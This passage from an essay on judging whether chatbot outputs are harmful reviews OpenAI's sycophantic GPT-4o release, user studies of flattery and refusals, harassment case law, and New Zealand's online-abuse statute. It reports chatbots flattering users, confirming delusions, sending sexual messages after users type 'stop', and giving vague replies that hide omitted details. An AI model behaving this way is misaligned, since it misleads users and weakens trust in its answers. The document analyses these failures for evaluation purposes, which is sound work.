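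The second was in the decision to release the model. OpenAI had run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the old one. The users seemed to like it. The company's other tests also generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

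This is OpenAI's own early account, and the company doesn't say how much of the change came from the ratings. It mentions other possible causes, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Still, OpenAI had good reason to defend its testing, and instead it said users' approval had misled it.

The same company also used feedback to discover the mistake. It monitored early use, including users' comments, for two days after the release, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Users' reactions were still useful as a warning, even though their approval had been a poor reason to release the update.

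OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and be willing to block a release because of testers' concerns, even when A/B tests looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Weighing long-term satisfaction would help with advice that users come to regret, but it would do less for someone who never discovers that the advice was bad, such as a man who stays convinced that his sister owed him an apology.

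### Displeasure without harm

Like approval, annoyance is an unreliable sign of whether an output is harmful, because people also get annoyed by replies that do them no harm.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people discussed flattery on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise more irritating than harmful. One described screaming inside whenever the chatbot praised a technical question instead of answering it. The praise wasted that user's time, but a user who notices and dismisses a compliment is probably in less danger from it than one who believes it.

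Some users tested the chatbot for flattery by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, comparing its answers with those of other chatbots, or asking the same question in a different tone to see whether the answer changed. Others instructed it to challenge them, switched to a competitor, or stopped discussing personal matters with it. One user disliked the compliments but had learned to skip them, so an evaluator reading that person's chats would find no objection.

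Opinions were also divided. The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour and about 10% expressed positive ones. They counted words to get these figures, so the near tie is only approximate. Some of the people who valued the chatbot's warmth were dealing with trauma or had little support elsewhere, and some credited it with keeping them alive. Those accounts deserve weight, but so do other users' worries that these people are the most likely to become dependent on it.

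The forum also contains the case of a user who had been confident in a project because ChatGPT kept praising it. After learning that the chatbot tended to please people, the user felt foolish, lost all motivation and gave up the project. The user would probably have given every earlier reply a thumbs-up, and the reaction came too late for those ratings to reflect it.

Studies like this one have the opposite limitation to the Replika study. People can discuss flattery only if they have noticed it, so the forum posts provide little evidence about users who believed the praise, and those users may have been the most affected.

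Refusals are a clearer example of replies that displease users without harming them. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate chatbot replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious, collecting 3,840 ratings. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be told to imagine wanting them for a light-hearted book or to offend a particular group. The reply might help fully, refuse flatly, refuse with an explanation, suggest something else, or give only vague and general information.

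Flat refusals produced the worst reactions. Participants preferred full help even when they were playing someone with a bad motive, and the motive had almost no effect on their ratings overall. Annoyance therefore doesn't prove harm, because by that measure refusing to help someone insult a minority would rank among the most harmful responses a chatbot could give.

The participants were playing a role, and the researchers could not check how seriously they took it. The researchers had also made sure that no reply contained anything truly harmful, so no participant was approving of dangerous instructions. The study still measured how people react to being helped or refused, and those reactions show that their displeasure can have little to do with harm.

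The researchers also asked participants a more moral question, what the chatbot should have done, but this did not solve the problem because the answers depended partly on what it had just done. Users' survey answers about whether a reply was appropriate may therefore partly reflect the chatbot's influence.

Of the four kinds of refusal, people minded the vague reply least. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the researchers designed it to look cooperative while leaving out the useful details without saying so, and some people may have minded it less because they didn't realise what was missing. That would matter little if they had asked for jokes, but it would be serious for someone who needed to know whether two medicines were safe together and left thinking the chatbot had told them.

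Annoyance at a refusal can still be justified, because some people badly need the help. To judge whether a refusal was harmful, an evaluator has to know what the user needed and whether they could get it elsewhere. In ordinary use, refusals may account for few complaints. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in the conversations they sampled, and were about as common before positive feedback as before negative feedback.

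### From a signal to a finding

An evaluator can use these signals without asking more of them than they can provide. One workable procedure has five steps.

1. Open an inquiry on weak evidence. A single complaint that describes an incident is enough, and so is a "stop" in a transcript, a run of thumbs-down ratings, a rise in complaints after an update, or a tester's feeling that something is wrong. The only cost is that somebody has to read some conversations. The evaluator should also read a random sample of chats with no complaint, and some with very high ratings, since flattery and successful manipulation are likely to be found there.

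2. Read the whole conversation to find out what the user was reacting to. An angry message may be about a crash, a price rise or a refusal. A complaint about the companion app's sexual messages is much more useful if the transcript shows the user typing "stop" and the messages continuing.

3. Use each signal to support only the finding that it fits. A detailed complaint, an objection in the next message or a careful interview can support a finding that this user was upset. Many separate complaints about the same behaviour can also help to show that a reasonable person would object, provided that people give good reasons. A thumbs-down or a deleted account is too ambiguous to do either alone. To show that the user suffered a lasting injury, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the chat, such as medical records, bank statements or the accounts of people who know them.

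4. Never clear an output because of a thumbs-up, thanks, a long conversation, a return visit, a good satisfaction score or a low complaint rate. Each is compatible with serious harm. A request made beforehand is different, because it changes what the chatbot was responding to. An adult who asked for a sexual story has given a reason to judge that story differently, but an adult who gave a thumbs-up to a joke between two unwanted advances has said nothing about the advances.

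5. If there is no usable signal, record the user's reaction as unknown. Many databases have only a box for complaints, and an empty box is easy to read as "not upset".

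## Judging outputs when the user is unbothered or used to them

Sometimes an evaluator learns that the user did not mind an output. The user may say so in an interview, or the log may show months of friendly conversation around messages that most people would find offensive. People stay calm for very different reasons, sometimes because of what the chatbot did, yet the user-reaction test seems to settle such cases in the company's favour.

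### Six reasons for not reacting

A user may show no distress when a chatbot does something a reasonable person would normally object to, such as sending unwanted sexual messages. The table gives six possible explanations and what each means under the two tests.

| Why the user did not react | Objective test | User-reaction test |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice: she asked for this, knowing what it would be like | Usually not harmful, because the request changes the circumstances | Not harmful |
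| Robust temperament: she did not want it but shrugged it off | Harmful | Not harmful |
| Habituation: it upset him at first and no longer does | Harmful | Harmful in the early weeks, not harmful now |
| Not noticing: she did not realise what the chatbot was doing | Harmful if a reasonable person who knew the facts would object | Not harmful, unless she finds out and minds |
| Dependence: he needs the app so much that he overlooks the rest | Harmful, and his reliance may make it worse | Not harmful while he feels content |
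| Fear of losing the service: she minds but keeps quiet | Harmful | Harmful if feelings count, not harmful if only complaints do |

Under the objective test, normally only a user's informed choice changes whether an output counts as harmful, and that choice has to cover what the chatbot did. For example, an adult who turned on a romantic setting has not agreed to messages that arrive after he types "stop".

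The user who rolled her eyes and changed the subject is hard to upset. Her calm is good evidence that the messages did her little harm, but not that they are harmless, because the next person to receive them may be more easily upset.

Users who depend on a chatbot and users who are afraid to complain about it look alike in a log, because both keep using the app without complaining. The dependent user may feel happy as long as the chatbot is available, while the fearful user is unhappy and hides it. Anyone who remembers Replika removing erotic role-play in 2023 has some reason to worry that a complaint could lead to the loss of a feature they value.

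These explanations can overlap. The user who is now used to the messages and scrolls past them may also have grown dependent on the app during the same months, and he may not know whether habituation or dependence keeps him from complaining.

### What makes conduct unwelcome

American harassment law has long distinguished wanting something from putting up with it. In *Meritor*, the trial court ruled against Mechelle Vinson partly because it thought any sexual relationship with her manager was voluntary. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have asked whether she had indicated "by her conduct" that the advances were unwelcome. An employee who agrees to sex because she fears for her job has acted voluntarily in one sense, but she has not welcomed it.

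*Unwelcomeness Reconsidered*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, points out a tension in this answer. Joining in does not defeat a claim, yet the victim apparently has to show her objection outwardly. Many lower courts have stressed the need for an outward objection. In a 2003 case, a judge thought a car saleswoman's refusal was unclear because she sometimes added "I'm busy" or "not now" when she told a colleague "no". In 2012, an appeals court rejected a man's disability harassment claim because he had sometimes returned a co-worker's insults, even though he had repeatedly asked the co-worker to stop calling him "stupid" and "idiot". In 2019, another employee lost after replying "No offense taken" to a supervisor's off-colour joke. That claim might have failed anyway, since one joke is rarely severe or pervasive, but the reply was weak evidence of how she felt.

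Critics have attacked the requirement for decades. The law professor Susan Estrich wrote in 1991 that it "holds women responsible for their own torment". Camille Hébert, another law professor, would drop the requirement and ask only whether the victim found the conduct abusive, which *Harris* requires anyway. She notes that courts have generally not made victims of racial or religious harassment prove that it was unwelcome. The EEOC took a similar view in its 2024 guidance, which it has since withdrawn.

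*Unwelcomeness Reconsidered* agrees, but warns that judges who doubt a woman's story under one heading will probably doubt it under another. So it also proposes that the employer must raise and prove the claim that she welcomed the conduct, and that a jury should normally decide any dispute about it. The note draws on research into why people stay silent. In one experiment, women who imagined a job interviewer asking sexually harassing questions expected to feel angry, but women who faced such questions reported being afraid. Outsiders therefore tend to expect more protest than they would see.

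The best argument for the requirement is fairness to someone who honestly believed the other person was willing. Under the EEOC's 1990 guidance, an employee who had willingly taken part in sexual conduct had to tell the other person clearly when it was no longer welcome. According to the note, however, later rules on employers' liability already deal with notice. Notice is even less of a problem with a chatbot, because a user who types "stop" gives it in writing to the company's own system.

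The proposal about the burden of proof also suits chatbots. A company that relies on a user's consent should be able to show the setting she chose or the request she typed. The company has the records, so asking it for evidence that she consented is fairer than asking her to show that she objected firmly enough.

### Joining in, and a private life elsewhere

Lisa Burns worked at a stereo speaker factory in Iowa, where the owner made sexual advances to her. She had posed nude for a magazine, and colleagues passed copies around and taunted her about them. The trial judge found that the advances were unwelcome, but thought a woman who had posed nude would not have been offended by them.

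The federal appeals court reversed the trial judge twice in *Burns v. McGregor Electronic Industries, Inc.* After the first reversal (Wollman, 1992), he accepted that a reasonable person would have found the workplace abusive, but ruled for the employer again because Burns had posed for magazine photographs. In the second appeal, Lay (1993) held that posing for a magazine outside work was "not material" to whether she found the owner's conduct offensive, and ordered judgment in her favour.

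Lay relied on an earlier case against the airline USAir, in which a trial judge had assumed that a woman who used foul language could not be offended by it. The appeals court called this an error and said the judge should have asked whether she welcomed the particular conduct from the particular man. By the same reasoning, a user who writes erotic stories with one chatbot has not invited sexual messages from another, and a user who flirted last week can still object today.

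Burns had not posed at work, so her case did not settle what happens when an employee joins in there. *Carr v. Allison Gas Turbine* (1994) came closer to settling that. Mary Carr was the first woman in a tinsmith shop at General Motors, and the men made derogatory sexual comments to her every day. The trial judge ruled for the company, partly because Carr had sworn, told dirty jokes and once put her hand on a man's thigh. The appeals court reversed the decision, with one judge dissenting. Chief Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the two sides were not in equal positions, since she was one woman among many men and her vulgarity could hardly frighten them.

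Three years earlier, the same appeals court had ruled the other way in *Reed v. Shepard*. Male colleagues had handcuffed a jail employee to a toilet and put an electric cattle prod between her legs. She sometimes joined in with lewd jokes and suggestive gifts, saying it was "real important to me to be accepted". The court still found strong evidence that she had welcomed the men's behaviour. *Carr* is the better guide, because a wish to fit in explains her jokes at least as well as enjoyment does.

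Few users need a chatbot to accept them the way Reed needed her colleagues to. They may still play along for other reasons, such as curiosity about how the chatbot will respond. A user's crude reply is therefore some evidence that she welcomed a crude conversation, but it cannot outweigh a later request to stop.

In *Burns*, Lay wrote that conduct is unwelcome if it was both uninvited and offensive to the victim. The messages to the unbothered user were uninvited but did not offend her, so they were not unwelcome by that definition. Evaluators of chatbot outputs should not copy this definition without thought, because it is more useful to record separately that she did not want the messages and that they did not upset her.

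### Where crude talk is normal

A company might also defend an output by saying that everyone on such apps is used to it. Employers have made the same argument about conduct in offices and on building sites, with mixed success.

*Rabidue v. Osceola Refining* (1986) is the best-known decision in their favour. At Vivienne Rabidue's workplace, a supervisor from another department routinely made obscene comments about women, and male employees displayed pictures of naked women. The majority of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against her. It told judges to consider how much obscenity there had been before and after a plaintiff arrived, and what she could reasonably have expected when she chose to work there. Judge Damon Keith objected in dissent that this approach would preserve ideas of reasonable behaviour "fashioned by the offenders".

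In *Gross v. Burggraf Construction* (1995), the Tenth Circuit judged a truck driver's complaint by the standards of a construction site where men and women both swore. It upheld the decision to end her harassment claim without a trial. According to *Unwelcomeness Reconsidered*, courts still quote the Tenth Circuit's remark that Congress had not intended "a magical transformation in the social mores of American workers".

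The Sixth Circuit itself took a different view in *Williams v. General Motors* (1999). The trial judge had ruled against Marilyn Williams, a factory worker who complained of sexual remarks and hostile pranks. The appeals court revived her claim and rejected the idea that a woman gives up protection by entering a male-dominated trade. It pointed out that under such a rule, the worse a workplace became, the harder it would be for a woman there to prove harassment.

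In *Reeves v. C.H. Robinson* (2010), Ingrid Reeves's colleagues at a sales office in Alabama used degrading words for women every day and played a crude radio programme. Most of the talk was not about her, and the men had spoken that way before she came. The full Eleventh Circuit held that a jury could still find a hostile environment. It accepted that general swearing is not sex discrimination, but held that an employer could not excuse insults aimed at women by pointing out that the office was vulgar in other ways too.

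The argument in *Williams* matters most for chatbots, and the *Ellison* majority had a similar worry about common practices. If the objective test based reasonableness on what apps usually do, the reasonable person would get used to it along with everyone else.

A user's reasonable expectations should count for more here than they did in the office in *Rabidue*. People need jobs and often have few to choose from, whereas an adult can pick an erotic app from many and know roughly what it offers. Her expectations are relevant provided that the company described the app honestly, but they cover only the kind of content she chose, not everything that might come with it. Someone who asks for a swearing pirate has accepted bad language, but not insults about her sex.

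### When contentment adapts to the options

Philosophers have a related worry about treating contentment as proof that all is well. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox no longer wants what he cannot get, through a process he neither chose nor noticed. Elster asks why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have already adjusted to what the society offers.

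Elster does not think every change of this kind is suspect. A person may deliberately train herself to want less, which he calls character planning, or may try something and learn that she likes it. One way to tell the difference is to see whether the preference reverses when the options change. If the fox wanted the grapes again once someone lowered the branch, his indifference had come from being unable to reach them. Elster also argues that if a person was free both to do something and not to do it, necessity cannot have produced her wish to do it.

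The user who has grown used to the messages is like the fox in the fable of the sour grapes. He wanted the messages to stop, found that he couldn't stop them, and no longer cared. If the company fixed the "stop" command and he used it that evening, his earlier calm would look like resignation, but if he left the messages on, we would have more reason to believe that he didn't mind them.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a desert area of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them that their situation was neither normal nor inevitable. A satisfaction survey before the programme would have found little wrong. Nussbaum concludes that a government should ask what people are able to do and be,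 including whether they can live in good health and physical safety, as well as how satisfied they feel.

The usual reply is that this is paternalistic, because if an official can dismiss a woman's contentment as adaptation, nothing she says can count in favour of her own life. The philosopher Uma Narayan studied accounts of women in a Muslim community in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore veils. The women disliked some of the restrictions but valued the standing that came with them. She thought they were bargaining with limited options and that it was wrong to treat them as dupes. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, similarly objects to the assumption that disabled people can be happy only because they have lowered their expectations.

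The objection is serious for companion apps, because many outsiders find them distasteful. A widower who enjoys talking to a chatbot after dinner would have good reason to resent an evaluator who explained his pleasure away. Nussbaum's partial answer is to protect people's options without dictating how they use them. Someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast. Similarly, a company can make "stop" work for everybody and leave each adult free not to use it.

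That answer does not help when the user is mistaken about the facts. A man who is content because a chatbot has confirmed his delusion can tell it to stop, but he doesn't want to. But correcting him is less paternalistic than overruling his tastes, because he presumably wants to believe what is true.

### How reactions fade

People can quickly get used to disturbing films. Daniel Linz, Edward Donnerstein and Steven Penrod (1988) had male students watch two or five films, which were either violent "slasher" films or non-violent films about sex, some of them explicit. The men who watched slasher films became less anxious and depressed by them, and later felt less sympathy for the victim in a re-enacted rape trial than men who had seen no films. The non-violent sexual films had no such effect on how the men judged the trial, so the research does not show that sexual content in general dulls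 sympathy.

Desensitization can also wear off. Mullin and Linz (1995) showed men a series of sexually violent films. With each film, the men reacted less strongly and rated the material as less sexually violent. Three days after the last one, they had less sympathy for victims of domestic violence than a comparison group did, and thought the victims' injuries were less serious. After five days, the difference had disappeared.

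A Polish team, Wiktor Soral, Michał Bilewicz and Mikołaj Winiewski (2018), studied hate speech in two surveys and an experiment. People who encountered it more often were less sensitive to it and more prejudiced against the groups it attacked. The surveys alone could not show whether the exposure came first, because prejudiced people may seek out places where others share their views. The experiment gives some evidence that exposure itself has an effect.

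This evidence makes the habituated user's story plausible, but it is only indirect. The men in the film studies watched harm done to other people, while he receives the messages himself. They also watched over a period of days, and he has used the app for months, so five days away might not restore his first reaction.

Raters can also become used to harmful outputs. Someone who has read 300 abusive messages in a day may score the next one more leniently than she would have that morning. An evaluator can check for this by mixing a few early examples back in later and comparing the new scores with the original ones.

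### What Claude's users approved of

The largest study of approval alongside possible harm comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less in control of their own life:

- reality distortion, where the chatbot may lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion;
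- value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person; and
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or words that ought to express their own values, such as a message ending a relationship.

A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured each conversation's potential to have these effects. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

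To measure approval, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the baseline, which was the share across the whole sample. The table combines the results, with some of the odds taken from Anthropic's summary.

| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval, moderate or severe potential | Approval, signs that it happened |
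|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

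In the worst cases of reality distortion, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to tell users they were right that they were being stalked or were divine prophets. Some of the users who came to hold such beliefs ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Some lost money or faced legal trouble. Most still kept their beliefs, and they gave more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. They are a clear example of users who do not react because they have not noticed the harm.

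People who sent messages that Claude had written for them, by contrast, often regretted it. Some had let it script how they approached a romantic interest or confronted a relative, and later wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Their regret came sooner than that of people with delusions, perhaps because a lost relationship is easy to notice, while someone with a delusion can explain away the evidence against it.

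However, this contrast is partly due to how the researchers identified the two groups. They identified acted-on messages partly by looking for regret, and people who express regret will naturally give fewer thumbs-up ratings. They identified acted-on delusions by looking for people who had adopted the belief, which favours those who still held it. The approval figures therefore don't show how often people in general regret following a chatbot's advice.

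The higher approval for conversations with mere potential does not have that problem, and the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area. But it does not show that users liked the distorting part, because a rating covers the whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from people who don't.

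The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since rating a "moderate" conversation "severe" would pass. The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and the authors warn that their estimates are not precise.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users were seldom passive. They asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", usually accepted the answer, and rarely pushed back. The researchers do not treat this as harmful in itself, because adults sometimes choose to defer to someone else. But a person who asks "am I crazy?" is asking for an honest answer, so the request is not consent to a false one and does not excuse it.

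The study cannot show whether anyone grew used to Claude, because it looked at each conversation separately. Among the rated interactions, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during the year. People may have become more comfortable confiding in a chatbot, or different people may have been leaving ratings. The study mentions gradual habituation as a possibility but does not measure it.

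To learn whether users get used to a chatbot's outputs, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials that did so, neither of which found lasting benefits for well-being. In one of them, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied 3,532 people, some of whom used chatbots designed to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed talking to these chatbots less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and more desire for AI companionship in future, much like when a habit turns into dependence. Daily use might therefore become an increasingly poor sign of whether the user likes what happens in the app. The trial did not test whether people stop minding messages that once upset them, which remains an open question.

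### Telling consent from habituation

Four questions can help an evaluator decide whether a calm user has agreed to an output or only got used to it. None is conclusive, and each needs different evidence.

**Did the user choose it beforehand?** The evaluator should look for a request or setting that came before the output and described it fairly. A choice made on the first day is especially useful because repeated exposure can't have produced it. A choice buried in the terms of service is very weak evidence. The habituated user's early choice was for the messages to end. Later choices can count too, since people are entitled to change their minds, but the evaluator should check whether the user asked for the new content or just didn't refuse it again.

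**Can they stop it?** Answering this requires testing the app rather than reading its help page. If "stop" works at once without ending the whole relationship, a user who leaves the content on has probably accepted it. If the only way out is to delete a companion they have had for two years, staying is weak evidence that they accept it. The unbothered user and the habituated user both typed "stop" and kept getting the messages, so the answer is no for both. This is the easiest of the four questions to answer, since a tester can find out in an afternoon.

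**Would a new user object?** The evaluator can show the output to people who have not spent months with the app. They need to know what the user asked for, or they will object to role-play he set up or a private joke they don't understand. If something disturbs nearly all of them but long-term users ignore it, habituation is a likely explanation, but users who disliked it may also have left, so that only the tolerant ones remain. Comparing a user's present reaction with his reaction in his first month helps to separate the two explanations.

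**Do they endorse it later?** The best time to ask users whether they endorse the messages is after a break from the app, when they know the relevant facts and have nothing to lose by answering honestly. For example, an interviewer could show a user who has grown used to the messages his early complaints next to last week's messages, and ask which reaction he now thinks was right. He might say that he had been prudish and has come to enjoy the messages, or that he gave up objecting. A dependent user may miss the app badly during the break and want the companion back without wanting the messages, so the interviewer should ask about the two separately.

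## Combining the two findings into a decision

An evaluator who knows how a reasonable person would take an output, and perhaps how the user took it, still has to turn those findings into a decision. The obvious options are to require that both findings indicate harm or to accept either one as enough. The evaluator can also use the reasonable-person test to decide whether the output was harmful and the user's reaction to decide how serious the harm was. Alternatively, a rule can ban a particular act outright, which makes both findings unnecessary.

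### Four ways to combine them

The table applies each form to the four users from the opening example. The first three received sexual messages after typing "stop", and the fourth was upset by a compliment on his haircut.

| Form | Distressed user | Unbothered user | Habituated user | Unusually sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | Harmful | Not harmful | Harmful at first, not now | Not harmful |
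| Either sufficient | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Objective threshold, reaction as gravity | Harmful, serious | Harmful, less serious | Harmful, most serious at first | Not harmful |
| Fixed rule: no sexual messages after "stop" | Breach | Breach | Breach | No breach |

A company could also reverse the third form, opening a case only when a user complains and then grading it by how a reasonable person would react. Like requiring both findings, this misses cases where the user doesn't complain.

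A fixed rule still requires an objective judgment. Whoever writes the rule decides in advance that an act is bad enough to ban, and later judges only check whether it happened.

New Zealand has tried most of these forms in its law on online abuse, and its courts have shown that the choice between them can matter a lot.

### New Zealand's three-part offence

New Zealand Parliament's *Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015* makes it a crime to cause harm by posting a digital communication, which includes sending a text message. Under section 22, prosecutors must prove that:

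- the sender intended to harm the victim;
- the post would harm "an ordinary reasonable person in the position of the victim"; and
- the post did harm the victim.

New Zealand's Act defines harm as "serious emotional distress". The offence requires intent as well as both findings, that the communication would harm a reasonable person and that it did harm the victim. Australia's regulator needs only objective findings. An individual convicted under New Zealand's Act faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to NZ$50,000.

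The third requirement matters because the offence covers messages of any kind, true or false. Harvey (2017), in *Case Note*, explains that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had proposed an offence covering only messages that were grossly offensive, indecent, menacing or knowingly false, with a maximum of three months in prison. Parliament dropped those limits on content and raised the penalty, so proof of harm became the main thing separating a crime from ordinary unkindness.

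The Law Commission did not expect that proof to be difficult. It thought the message itself would usually show that the victim had suffered real distress.

### *Police v Iyer* and *Police v B*

*Police v Iyer* (2016) was the first case in which a court examined section 22 closely. A woman had separated from her husband and obtained a protection order against him. He threatened to post photographs of her online unless she stopped seeing other men. He then set up a Facebook page under a name close to hers, with pictures of her partly undressed and links to pornographic sites. A friend found the page and told her. The husband admitted to the police that he had posted the pictures.

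Judge Colin Doherty found enough evidence that the husband had meant to cause serious distress. He also found, by a narrow margin, that the page would harm a reasonable person in the wife's position. Her husband was trying to control her, had threatened her and evidently had access to her private data. Against that finding, there was no evidence that the page had spread widely.

The charge failed on the third requirement. The woman had been frustrated, anxious, angry and very upset, but the judge wanted more detail about her reactions and how long they lasted. According to the NZ Herald, he held that proving the post would harm "an objective person" was not enough. He dismissed the charge before the defence had to present its case.

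The police appealed to the High Court, where Justice Matthew Downs reversed the decision in 2017 (*Police v B*). He held that Doherty should have considered the descriptions of the woman's feelings together and in context instead of examining each one separately. Gibson (2017), in *Harmful Digital Communications Act case appealed in High Court*, quotes her evidence that she was "very upset for a long time" and felt unfit to work for a few days. Nobody had challenged that evidence, and her husband's threat had already frightened her.

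Downs held that serious emotional distress need not amount to a psychiatric illness, and that deciding whether distress is serious is partly a matter of fact and partly a value judgment. He gave four indicators:

- intensity, or how strongly the person felt it;
- duration;
- manifestation, or how it showed, for example in crying or time off work; and
- context, including whether a reasonable person in the same position would have suffered serious distress.

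He also advised caution about words such as "shock" and "depressed", because people use them loosely in what he called "the age of hyperbole".

After the reversal, Downs sent the case back to Doherty because the woman had already testified and been cross-examined, as RNZ's *Judge orders retrial in Facebook photo case* (2017) reported. The High Court had decided that the evidence could support a finding of serious distress, but Doherty now had to be sure of it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence called no evidence. In May 2017, Doherty considered everything together and found that the woman had suffered emotional distress. He dismissed the charge again because the prosecution had not proved that the distress was serious.

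Harvey, a retired judge of the same court, worries that the fourth indicator could lead a court to infer a victim's distress from the fact that most people would have been distressed. The court would then have answered only the objective question, not whether this victim was distressed. An evaluator who reasoned that way would record the unbothered user as distressed. Context can still help an evaluator interpret what a user said or did, but the user must have given some sign of a reaction. For example, a user who writes "ugh, again?" after the fifth sexual message may be amused or upset, and it helps to know that she had typed "stop" an hour earlier.

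### When the victim is hard to upset

Later cases show how much a conviction can depend on the victim's reaction. In one case summarised by the District Court of New Zealand (2018), a woman posted abuse about someone who had a sexual relationship with her former partner. The victim said in a statement that they had wanted to die after reading the posts, and the judge convicted the woman.

The District Court of New Zealand (2021) summarises a case that had the opposite outcome. A man had sent his former partner texts that referred to death and killing, and one threatened to burn down her mother's house. The texts made her angry, but the judge found that she had not suffered serious emotional distress and discharged him. The judge added that the man had been lucky and would go to jail if he carried on and came back on "a properly-laid charge".

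Anyone who received those texts could reasonably have been terrified, but the man benefited because the victim he chose was not. The judge's warning suggests that the police had picked the wrong offence. In a legal system, other laws may cover the cases missed by a test that requires both findings, but a chatbot policy may have no other rule that covers them.

The same person can also react differently to different posts. Neal (2023), in *Prosecution fails to prove who sent 'threatening' messages from joint Facebook account*, describes a court official who was distressed by a post accusing him of using drugs. The judge thought this post only "nudged at the definition of harm", but she found that another, which showed a garage door near his home with a remark about a "drive-by", did meet the definition. The charge still failed because nobody could prove who had sent it.

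### Dropping the proof of harm

New Zealand's *Harmful Digital Communications (Unauthorised Posting of Intimate Visual Recording) Amendment Act 2022* moved intimate recordings from section 22 to a separate offence, section 22A. Prosecutors now have to show that someone posted an intimate recording knowing that the person in it had not consented, or being reckless about whether they had. They do not have to prove intent to harm or any distress. The maximum penalty is the same as under section 22.

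On facts like those in *Iyer*, a court would no longer have to measure the woman's distress. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Changes to New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Law*, this is because sharing such a recording without permission is "inherently harmful". Louisa Wall, the member of parliament who proposed the change, told Scoop that people shouldn't do it without the person's consent.

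The Privacy Commissioner (2021) agreed that such sharing is inherently harmful but could not support the bill as drafted. The office had seen no evidence that the harm requirement was blocking prosecutions. Between 2016 and 2020, courts found 68% to 76% of charges under the Act proved. But that range covers every offence under the Act and excludes any cases the police never brought because they expected to lose.

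The Privacy Commissioner also worried about teenagers. A girl who receives an unsolicited nude picture might forward it to her friends without realising that this is a crime. A rule that requires no intent to harm covers her as well as a vengeful former husband. Parliament partly addressed such concerns by reducing the proposed maximum sentence from three years to two and exempting anyone with a "reasonable excuse".

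Parliament could drop the requirement to prove harm from section 22A because that section describes a particular kind of picture and a particular wrong. If it had also dropped the requirement from section 22, judges would have had to convict people for hurtful messages even when nobody was harmed.

A narrow rule can miss cases very similar to those it covers. The Act's definition of an intimate recording does not expressly include pictures made with AI. Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that Laura McClure, another member of parliament, had told a committee that police still have to prove intent to harm in such cases and tend not to pursue them. New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), which she sponsors, would add to the definition images that someone has "created, synthesised, or altered" without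 the subject's consent. England and Wales already have an offence of creating an intimate image without consent, according to Bailie's *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026). Under such a rule, the colleague in the fake nude picture would not have to show how upset she was.

The 2015 Act also made it a crime in New Zealand to incite someone to kill themselves even if that person never attempts it. A chatbot policy can copy this fixed rule directly, since evaluators shouldn't have to wait to see whether encouragement to commit suicide had any effect.

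### Lower thresholds for lighter measures

New Zealand's courts can also order someone to take a post down, correct it or apologise, without convicting anyone. Most applicants must show a serious, threatened or repeated breach of one of ten principles, such as the one against harassment, that has caused or is likely to cause harm. Actual distress can therefore meet the harm requirement, but it isn't necessary. In *Ives v Ives* (2023), a District Court judge relied on the harm that was likely to result from an accusation of serious crime sent to a person's employer and the media.

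Distress without a breach is not enough. *High Court reset*, a note by the law firm Simpson Grierson, describes a failed attempt to restrain a journalist's reporting. The High Court held that an applicant must first show a likely serious breach of the principles, however distressing the reporting is.

Once an applicant has met the threshold, the judge chooses an order, taking into account how much harm the post caused or was likely to cause. This is the third form, which uses the reaction to measure seriousness.

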